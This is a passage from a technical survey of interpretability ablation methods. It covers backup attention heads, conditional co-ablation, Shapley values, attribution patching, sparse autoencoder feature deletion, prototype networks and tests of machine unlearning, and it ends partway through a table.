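In the backup circuit from earlier, deleting B does nothing while A is present and removes the whole output once A is gone, so B gets a high score. Irrelevant components and components that contribute independently of A both score zero, because deleting them has the same effect whether or not A is present.

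*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some commonly used information about the intact model can't reveal a backup. The proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its deletion. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the output is

q + (1 − q)b

1. In the intact model, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Deleting b or n has no effect, and the gradient of the output with respect to each is zero.
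2. Any score that uses only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must therefore give b and n the same value.
3. After the primary set is gone, q is 0 and the output equals b. Deleting b now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while deleting n still does nothing.

A second proof shows that the change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions between u and members of the primary set. With three primary heads, this sum has three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without calculating each term, although terms with opposite signs can cancel.

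### Recovering the IOI backups

The researchers tested the method by giving it the three name movers as the primary set and checking whether the eight documented backups ranked highly among the other 141 heads. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score from the intact model. The top of the list was less accurate, with four of the eight backups in the first eight places and six in the first twenty.

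The result depended on deleting the right heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the model's predictions. Using these as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding its scale at the original values raised the score to 0.983.

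An incomplete primary set scored well, at 0.94 with one name mover and 0.97 with two. Adding unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering the score to 0.92 with one unrelated head and 0.74 with four.

Despite the proof, the intact model can still contain clues. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength tracks the name movers' gave 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96. The proof doesn't cover these scores because they use relationships between components or knowledge of what a name mover does. They also depend on knowing something about the primary heads.

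The method also helped complete the circuit. When the researchers deleted the name movers from a circuit without backups, its response differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Choosing heads by their effect after the name movers were gone, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, reduced it further, to 0.18. But that ranking had an ROC-AUC of only 0.758, so a circuit can score well on this completeness measure without containing the documented backups.

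### Other circuits and models

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The researchers tried four primary sets with three kinds of prompt each, and measured how much each remaining head contributed to the repair. Heads with higher scores tended to contribute more in 11 of the 12 experiments, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. Here the primary set was four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. In every model, deleting these four together with the ten highest-ranked remaining heads did more damage than deleting them with ten random heads. But deleting the heads selected by conditional co-ablation did the most damage of the six selection methods in only four models. There were no documented backups to compare against, and deleting heads can do a lot of damage even if they aren't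 backups.

### Freezing downstream components

Another approach is to hold later components at their original values during a deletion. On the IOI task, this reversed the apparent importance of the name movers and their backups, as described earlier. Direct effects take little compute to measure for all components, but they miss any influence that passes through other components. Holding only some components fixed preserves more of this influence, but the experimenter has to choose which ones.

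Freezing exposes a component that has a dormant backup, but it misses the redundancy in an OR gate, where the other branch is already active.

Chen and colleagues found OR gates by restoring components, a method with the opposite weakness. If a dormant backup produced no output in the original run, pasting in its original output restores nothing.

An experimenter can look for backups by deleting the primary set and then freezing one candidate at a time at its original output. If the margin falls further, the candidate's response to the deletion was helping. This method takes about one run per candidate and needs the same starting set as conditional co-ablation. On the IOI task, freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Freezing the heads that tracked the name movers most closely lowered it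 by 1.97, although only three of them were documented backups.

### Shapley values

Instead of fixing the surrounding conditions, researchers can average over them. The Shapley value, from game theory, imagines adding components back one at a time in every possible order and gives each component its average improvement. For a network with n components, the value for component i is

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

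The sum is over every subset S that excludes i, V(S) is performance when only S remains active, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of size |S|.

Exact calculation is practical only for a few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies it to the three inputs of an attention head (query, key and value), which have only eight combinations. For larger networks, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) samples random orders and concentrates on the components most likely to matter. In an image classifier with 17,216 filters, deleting the 20 with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 8%, while deleting 20 random filters did not change it. On a smaller network, the method still needed thousands of samples for most filters.

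A Shapley value can credit a dormant backup without identifying it as a backup. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows that two perfectly redundant parts each get a value of ½. So do two parts that are both necessary, and two independent parts that each contribute half of the output. A Shapley value also averages over runs with most of the network missing, where spoofing may be severe.

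Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, replace the single value with three. They measure how much a component reduces the loss when added to every possible combination of the others:

- Its unique contribution is the smallest reduction.
- Its redundancy is the reduction when it acts alone minus the smallest reduction.
- Its synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction when it acts alone.

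If each circuit's full output reduces the loss by 1, the scores for one component are:

| Circuit | Shapley value | Unique | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either component sufficient | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both components necessary | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each contributes half | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

These scores distinguish redundancy from joint necessity, but not a dormant backup from a component that was already active. They also bring back the problem of having too many subsets to test. Aghilar and colleagues could test every combination in the IOI circuit because they considered only ten heads.

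### Gradient methods

Attribution patching (AtP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every component at once. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that AtP can miss important components when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a correction called GradDrop.

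Suppose a component directly raises a logit by 1.0 and, in response, a later layer lowers it by 0.90. The total effect is 0.10. If attribution patching (AtP) overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, it estimates the total effect as 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component looks unimportant.

GradDrop repeats the gradient calculation 12 times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. Blocking the compensating layer gives an estimate of 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop then adds the absolute values and divides by 11, one less than the number of layers, which gives (1.0 + 0 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the estimate is now large enough to draw attention to the component.

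This helps find primary components whose contribution later layers partly cancel. It can't find a perfectly dormant backup, whose gradient is zero in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compared the methods on the 141 candidate heads. The number of passes excludes the shared run of the intact model:

| Ranking | Forward passes | Backward passes | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 141 | 0 | 0.603 |
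| AtP | 1 | 1 | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 12 | 12 | 0.665 |
| Ablation after deleting the name movers | 142 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Growth from pairwise interactions only | 567 | 0 | 0.927 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | about 24 | about 24 | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 | 0 | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after deleting the name movers. With that comparison, AtP\* does almost as well as full ablation in far fewer passes, but it is only an approximation and requires a known target answer. Conditional co-ablation is still practical for attention heads. It took six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with 48 prompts on one GPU.

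### Searching without a starting set

Conditional co-ablation requires knowing at least part of the primary set. If a perfect backup compensates for the loss of any primary component, single ablations won't identify any of them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid this requirement with a program called JuntaLearner. It repeatedly draws sets of heads, replaces their activations together, and learns to favour sets whose replacement does the most damage. It can also hold some later heads at their original values. The sets start large, so that one set can include both a primary head and its backup. They then shrink. On five tasks in three models, the heads it chose were more necessary for the target task than those chosen by gradient methods, and the effects of deleting them were more specific to that task. But its single ranking doesn't distinguish heads that were active in the intact model from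 those that became important only after a deletion.

Random joint ablations offer a simpler way to search. Kramár and colleagues include each component in a deletion with probability p, then subtract the average effect of deletions without the component from the average effect of deletions with it. If only pairwise interactions matter, the expected result is

effect(a) + p × (sum of a's interactions with all other components)

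They treat the second term as an error because they want to estimate the effect of deleting *a* alone, but the term is useful for finding backups. A backup with no effect of its own and an interaction of 0.7 with one other component would score 0.07 at p = 0.1. Detecting such a small value could take many runs, and raising p to increase it would damage the model more.

Researchers can also use a model's weights to choose which heads to delete together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads using only their weights. In six models, it then compares the damage from deleting the known induction heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group. The damage from deleting the two parts separately doesn't add up to the damage from deleting the whole group, which suggests that the group contains redundant heads.

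Backups are harder to find for concepts than for attention heads, because heads form a short, fixed list, while a concept could lie along any direction in the residual stream. Sparse autoencoder features provide a list of candidates, but it is usually much longer. In a model of single-cell biology, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) took eight sets of three features and deleted all seven possible combinations within each set. A companion study had tested 20 pairs and found that deleting both features always did less than the sum of their separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy, but if one feature were a hidden backup for the other, deleting both would do more than that sum. Both studies measured changes in later features, so they don't show whether other features would preserve the model's behaviour.

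A researcher could apply conditional co-ablation to a concept by deleting its known direction, then ranking other features by how much their effects grow. The ranking would be hard to check, because even for attention heads, the IOI circuit was the only one with documented backups to compare it against.

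## What does deleting one sparse autoencoder feature or prototype show?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a list of candidate concepts, each with its own direction, so they can delete one without collecting labels or training a probe. The effect is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because the SAE is a separate network, and training it differently produces a different list.

### Training the dictionary

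Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Just before its final decision, the classifier has a vector x of 768 numbers for each square of a 7 × 7 grid over the picture. The SAE's encoder turns x into 8,192 coefficients, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation, x̂:

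z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

L = mean squared difference between x̂ and x + 0.01 × average size of the coefficients

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Other designs control sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

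Nothing in L refers to human concepts. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them most, and the names are often approximate. One of Sharma's features was mostly active on rear landing gear and sometimes on engines, and all 50 of its strongest examples came from Boeing 737s. If deleting it changed a prediction, you wouldn't know whether the classifier depended on landing gear or on something else about 737s.

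### Deleting a feature but keeping the error

An SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly. If h is the activation, dᵢ the direction of feature i and zᵢ its coefficient, then

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant and e is the reconstruction error. To ablate feature j, the experimenter subtracts its term and leaves everything else alone, including the error:

h′ = h − zⱼdⱼ

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that setting the coefficient to zero, running the decoder and passing the result to the next layer also removes e, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the feature with the loss of e.

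Suppose h = (5, 2), and the SAE has one feature for each entry, with coefficients 4.5 and 1.8 and no constant. The error is then (0.5, 0.2). Suppose the model's logit equals the first entry of h, so feature 2 does not affect it.

| Intervention | Activation | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Delete feature 1, keep the error | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Delete feature 2, keep the error | (5, 0.2) | 5 | 0 |
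| Reconstruct without deleting anything | (4.5, 1.8) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruct with feature 2 deleted | (4.5, 0) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, an irrelevant feature seems to have an effect of 0.5, but that effect comes entirely from dropping the reconstruction error. Sharma avoided this by comparing each ablated reconstruction with an unablated one, which here gives the correct effect of zero. In a deeper network, however, that comparison measures the feature's effect in a model that the reconstruction has already disturbed.

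An SAE's reconstruction error can be much larger than the change made by deleting features. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, the error was nearly half as long as the activation, while deleting 16 features removed a part only 5.7% as long as the activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the SAEs for Pythia-70M left 1–15% of the variance unexplained, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

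Keeping the error has a drawback too, because it can preserve part of the deleted concept. In the second row of the table, 0.5 of the first entry remains after the experimenter deletes its feature. Such remainders are normal because the sparsity penalty shrinks coefficients, so ablating a feature often removes less than projecting out the same direction. The error can also contain whole concepts that the dictionary lacks. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs specialised in rarer concepts and found that their additional features explained some of the variance that a general SAE had left in its error.

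### When a feature isn't a concept

Even with no error, one feature may not correspond to one concept. A larger dictionary often divides a concept between several features, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested for this by training probes to identify a word's first letter from a limited number of SAE features. For the letter L, a probe with two features did much better than a probe with one, so the dictionary had split "starts with L". For N, the second feature added little. If an experimenter deletes only one feature of a split concept, the others still represent the concept on many inputs.

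Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for text about algebra combines a general "maths" direction and a perpendicular "algebra" direction, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would need coefficients totalling 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between the directions can produce the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41. The penalty is lower for the same reconstruction, so training favours a dictionary in which the maths feature is inactive on algebra and the algebra feature carries both kinds of information.

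Absorption can make an ablation misleading. If an algebra feature has absorbed the general maths feature, the maths feature is inactive on text about algebra. Deleting it there subtracts zero and changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on recognising maths. Deleting the algebra feature also removes the general maths information, so the model may seem to depend on algebra specifically. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption.

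*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often features are inactive on text that should activate them. The researchers gave a language model examples that activated a feature, had it write ten similar texts, and checked whether the feature was active on those too. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with clear meanings. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

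These figures probably understate the problem, because Tian and colleagues first excluded rare features and features that depended on a long context. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider. An experimenter should therefore check that the feature was active on the test prompts before interpreting a null result.

If two SAE features have the same direction, deleting one may remove only part of what they represent. The SAE can represent an amount of 5 with one coefficient of 5 or two of 2.5. Both options have the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so the training objective doesn't favor using one feature over using both. If the SAE uses both, deleting either one removes only half of the amount.

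### Nine features at once, or one at a time

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a case where a few features mattered a great deal. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that paired sets of words with arbitrary labels. One prompt, for example, paired "produce" and "smell" with the label "find". The model then saw one of these sets mixed with distracting words and had to give the set's label.

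They looked for features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of the examples, and consistently across different pairings. They then deleted all of these features together, keeping the reconstruction error. As a control, they deleted 20 random sets of features of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. They tested only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100%.

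| SAE type | Features deleted | Accuracy | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |

The TopK result is strong evidence that the nine features together carry something the model needs for this task. It doesn't show that each feature is necessary, or that any stands for a concept a person would recognise. With the ReLU SAE, deleting more features did far less damage on the same model, layer and task. A researcher with only that SAE would have concluded that the task relied much less on a small set of features.

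Hoang and colleagues also found that deleting the same feature often changed different logits in different prompts. This was especially common for features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt, as you'd expect if the feature helps with an operation and the prompt supplies the word. Averaging the change in one fixed token's logit could miss such a feature, so it is better to measure the change in the correct answer's logit for each prompt.

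In contrast, Sharma's experiment on aircraft found that suppressing a feature changed no predictions. He chose eight features with recognisable visual themes and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Suppressing a feature across the whole picture lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average. Blurring the 3 × 3 region around the feature's strongest location lowered the logit by 4.503 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a random region changed 4.5%.

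The effect was probably small because the other features at the same layer already contained enough evidence for the right aircraft. Self-repair is an unlikely explanation, because after the SAE the network only averages the 49 vectors and passes the result to the final classification layers. Blurring removes much of the evidence for the right aircraft at once and can also create an unnatural image, so the gap between 0% and 22% doesn't measure how much information the SAE missed.

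The eight features did have some effect. Suppressing a feature associated with the wings and engines of Boeing 747s lowered the logit by 0.237, while suppressing random features changed it by about zero.

The language and aircraft results are compatible because Hoang and colleagues deleted whole sets of features that were consistently active during a task, while Sharma deleted single features that looked interpretable. Any one of the nine might also have had little effect alone. To test this, an experimenter would have to delete them both separately and together and calculate their interactions.

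An SAE's training also affects how widely it spreads information across its features. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a probe used a standard SAE's features to classify videos with 19.1% accuracy. Deleting the 50 features with the largest probe weights lowered accuracy to 16.3%, while deleting 50 random features had almost no effect. Other training objectives concentrated the probe's weight on fewer features. These deletions test what the probe uses, not what the original video model uses.

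### The same feature in another SAE

Features that stand for single words are useful to test because there is little doubt about what they mean. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted such features in models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families. In 178 of 208 layer tests, deleting them lowered the logit for their word significantly more than deleting comparable features did. Most of the effects were small. For ordinary nouns, the largest group, the logit fell by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of the deletions changed it by more than 0.1. For numbers, it fell by 0.522 on average.

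Cho and colleagues also converted the edited activation directly into token scores, without running the remaining layers, and checked whether the word kept a similar rank (no worse than twice its previous one). In Gemma-3-1B, the word did so for 91% of features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. In those cases, the activation still favoured the word without the deleted feature, so later layers can't have caused the result.

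The paper reports an even higher figure, 96–98%, for a third family of SAEs, LlamaScope. But the LlamaScope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the difference could partly come from the models.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the random seed. The seed sets the SAE's starting weights and other random choices during training. Li trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image encoder and paired each sampled feature with a counterpart in each of the other SAEs, choosing the pairs so that their directions matched as closely as possible overall. He then deleted the two features in separate runs and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

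error = Σ‖second change − first change‖² / Σ‖first change‖²

The sums are over a set of test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. If the second change had the same direction as the first but half its size, the pair would only just pass.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

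No pair passed when the second SAE had random, untrained directions, or when Li shuffled the pairs. This suggests that many features capture something another SAE also finds, but how many varies greatly with the layer and the dictionary.

Two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. Li showed that the difference between what two features contribute at the edited layer, measured in the same way as the output error, is

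1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the similarity of their activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions almost coincide (c = 0.98) and the strengths are equal (r = 1). If ρ is 0.95, the error is 0.14. If ρ is 0.6, it is 0.82, far above the limit. Using this formula with the same limit of 0.25, Li correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, without running the later layers.

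Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each deletion with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, and this raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in DINOv2's layer 6.

A deletion that doesn't carry over can still be a valid result, because the experimenter did subtract a vector from the model and the output did change. But it casts doubt on the claim that the model itself contains that feature as a distinct unit.

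Choosing the features with the largest effects can make this worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these features often depend on the seed and mainly help reconstruct a single direction that dominates the activations in some models. Treating that direction separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible. Li's results come from image encoders, so the share of ablations that carry over could be quite different in a language model.

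### Choosing which features to delete

Sparse autoencoders can have thousands of features, so researchers usually pick those whose activations correlate with a behaviour or whose directions match a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* split a truthfulness probe into features and tested several ways of choosing which features to delete in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers told the model to answer wrongly when judging whether factual statements were true, deleted 16 features at a time, and recorded how often its answer switched between "True" and "False".

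| How they chose the features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both the probe and gradient rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Match with the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Choosing features only by how well they align with the probe's direction works poorly, because a feature contributes its alignment times its activation to the probe's score. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. Choosing by both alignment and activation had almost as much effect as projecting out the probe's whole direction, which changed 18.1% of the answers.

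The deletions didn't make the model more honest. In a test of 800 statements, deleting the second group of features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement was true. Deleting more features didn't always have a larger effect. The share of changed answers peaked at 31% with 96 features deleted and fell to 10% with 126, because some of the additional features had been pushing in the opposite direction.

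*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason why scores based on activations can fail. Suppose an activation always has two equal entries, (X, X), and the output is the second entry. Raising the first entry by 1 doesn't change the output, even though a probe on that entry predicts the output perfectly and implies that it would rise by 1. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because a network that used the first entry instead would behave identically on every natural input. The experimenter has to intervene, or look inside the network at how the output responds to each entry.

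For a small change, the gradient gives that response. The estimated effect of deleting feature j is

effect ≈ −Σ zⱼ × (dⱼ · gradient of the output)

where the sum runs over token positions. This is attribution patching applied to SAE features. Guo and colleagues tested it on four language models. When deleting a feature changed the output, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The comparison is hard on the probe, which read only the last token and often predicted no change at all, and Guo and colleagues counted that as a wrong answer.

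In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A score based on activations ranked one feature first for this kind of question, but deleting it made almost no difference to the probability. Deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though it changed the activation only a quarter as much as deleting the top-ranked feature did.

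Gradients succeed here but did poorly in the table above, where the ranking used only the size of the gradient. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by how active the feature is. Their estimate is still local, and it became inaccurate for large interventions. It is therefore good for shortlisting features, but the experimenter should then test those features by deleting them.

### Removing gender from a classifier

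Marks and colleagues applied feature ablation to a practical problem in a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone.

They found 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. They then inspected the text that activated each one, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% would mean that it no longer depended on gender. The last column shows the accuracy on whichever of the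 four groups the classifier did worst on.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons deleted | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is good evidence that the original classifier used the deleted features to detect gender. General damage would have lowered accuracy on profession, but that accuracy rose by 27 points. The researchers chose the features without examples of male nurses or female professors. The comparison favored the neuron method, because Marks and colleagues selected neurons using the balanced data.

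The evidence applies to the 55 features as a group. It doesn't show which of them mattered, or that they contained only information about gender. Retraining the edited classifier on the original biased data raised accuracy on profession by another 4.6 points, so the deletion had probably disturbed some useful information too. The model was also very small and the task had only two professions.

Later work mostly supports the method, with less human judgement involved. *Decoding Dark Matter* used specialised SAEs and raised accuracy for the worst group to 88.5% without retraining. But it used balanced data to choose the features automatically, and SHIFT's main advantage is that it doesn't need such data. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs and replaced the human judge with a language model. Scores with and without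 this judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge only moderately changed how the SAEs compared. SHIFT remains a standard comparison for newer methods, including the one in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026).

### Deleting a prototype

Prototype networks seem to avoid most of these problems, because each class's score is just a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the prototypes:

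score for class c = Σ (weight of prototype j for class c) × (similarity to prototype j)

Deleting a prototype changes the score by exactly the prototype's weight times its similarity to the input. No later layer can respond, so the direct and total effects on the score are equal. Even so, the result may be weak evidence about whether the network depends on the concept the prototype seems to represent.

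Suppose a network classifies a bird as a cardinal because "cardinal" scores 7.05 and its closest rival, "tanager", scores 3.80. Two of the prototypes are near-duplicates that both respond to a red crest. The last column shows the effect of hiding the crest in the picture.

| Prototype | Weight | Similarity | Contribution | Contribution with crest hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crest | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
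| Red crest, near-duplicate | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.85 | 0.30 |
| Black face | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Total | | | 7.05 | 1.32 |

Deleting the first crest prototype lowers the score to 4.05, and deleting the second lowers it to 4.20. Neither deletion changes the answer, because both scores are still above the 3.80 for "tanager". Deleting both prototypes lowers the score to 1.20, so the network chooses "tanager" if the tanager score hasn't changed. An experimenter who tests one prototype at a time can therefore underestimate the crest's importance, even though the prototypes' contributions add exactly.

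Hiding the crest lowers the score by 5.73, and 0.48 of this drop comes from the black-face prototype. The network calculates all its similarities from the same earlier layers, and in this example those layers mix information about the crest with information about the face. Deleting the crest prototypes doesn't change those layers, so it can't reveal the part of the drop that comes from the black-face prototype.

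In real networks, the evidence is often spread over more than three prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that many prototypes are active on each image in a dataset of bird photographs. It also found that a standard pruning method, designed to remove prototypes that respond to the background, doesn't remove only those.

Whether a network needs a prototype also depends on which other prototypes are available. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) tried to remove 10 of the 21 prototypes in a skin-cancer classifier and found one that it couldn't remove without losing accuracy. It then generated 25 new prototypes and rejected 9 because they focused mainly on the background. With the other 16 available, it could remove all 10 targets and still match the original accuracy.

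That method searches for new weights that work well without the unwanted prototypes, so it tests whether the task can be done without them. To test whether the original classifier uses a prototype, the experimenter has to delete it and leave the other weights unchanged.

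## Does lost behaviour after unlearning show that the knowledge is gone?

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to remove some knowledge or ability, such as facts about a private person or hazardous biology. An ablation leaves the weights alone and tests only whether the model uses some information. People who use unlearning usually want to show that the information is gone, and lost behaviour is weak evidence of that.

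*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deletion, where no layer still represents the unlearned class, from suppression, where intermediate layers still represent it but the output doesn't show it. Suppose a model's last layer multiplies the amount of a concept by 3 and adds the result to a logit. Changing the 3 to 0 removes the concept's effect on the output, but earlier layers still represent the concept, so changing that one weight back restores the effect.

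Popular unlearning methods are likely to suppress knowledge, because none of them searches for the stored knowledge and removes it. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, and refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know". Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on unwanted topics towards a random direction.

### Asking the model questions

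The usual test is to ask the model about the unlearned topic. The WMDP benchmark, for example, has four-option questions related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so guessing gives 25%. A score near 25% shows that the model does no better than guessing in this format, but doesn't show why. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that a small Gemma model answered "A" to 62% of questions after unlearning with RMU, compared with 25% before. Some of its errors may therefore come from a damaged ability to choose between options.

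A lower score after unlearning isn't always better. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that never saw the data may still give partly correct answers, because it can guess sensibly or has read something related. A model that refuses every question scores lower, but refusing is a learned behaviour and doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

### Probing the hidden states

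A probe can look for traces of memorised text that a model no longer outputs. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised from paraphrases it hadn't, then tested them on a passage left out of the probes' training. In a four-layer transformer trained to recite one sentence, four of five unlearning methods stopped the recitation, but the probe's accuracy was still 100% after each of the five.

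A more informative experiment trained a model to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the text. The model learned to behave like the teacher and stopped reciting the text, but a probe on its activations still reached 92% accuracy, compared with at most 66% on the teacher's.

It is less clear what the probe was detecting. Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one depth of Pythia-70M, and the model still recited the memorised text almost as confidently as before. The direction marks text as memorised but contributes little to recalling it, so finding the direction after unlearning doesn't show that anyone could recover the passage. A Pythia model with random weights also produced more than half the trained model's average signal.

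Probes can also make erasure look better than it is. After Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide the signal, a new probe classified every held-out passage wrongly. Swapping the two labels would make this probe perfect, but an auditor who looks only for accuracy above 50% would conclude that nothing was left. Rupa and Andy therefore report whichever is higher, the accuracy or one minus the accuracy. This raises the score of an uninformative probe above 50%, so the score has to be compared with the same score on shuffled labels.

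### Patching activations between models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test whether another model can still use what the unlearned model represents. They compare three models:

- The full model has learned everything, including the facts to be forgotten.
- The retain model has had the same training without those facts.
- The unlearned model started as the full model and then went through unlearning.

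They run the full model on a question and its answer, and replace one layer's activations with the retain model's at the positions that predict the answer. Let R(l) be the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability at layer l. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a fall of U(l). If the knowledge is gone, the unlearned model's activations should do as much damage as the retain model's. The score is

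depth = Σ R(l) × clip(U(l)/R(l), 0, 1) / Σ R(l)

where "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums include only layers where R(l) exceeds 0.05. A score of 1 means that the knowledge is as absent as in the retain model, and 0 means that it is intact.

In one example, a model trained to prefer "I don't know" had supposedly forgotten that the answer to a question was "historical fiction". These are the results for some of its layers:

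| Layer | R(l) | U(l) | Share erased |
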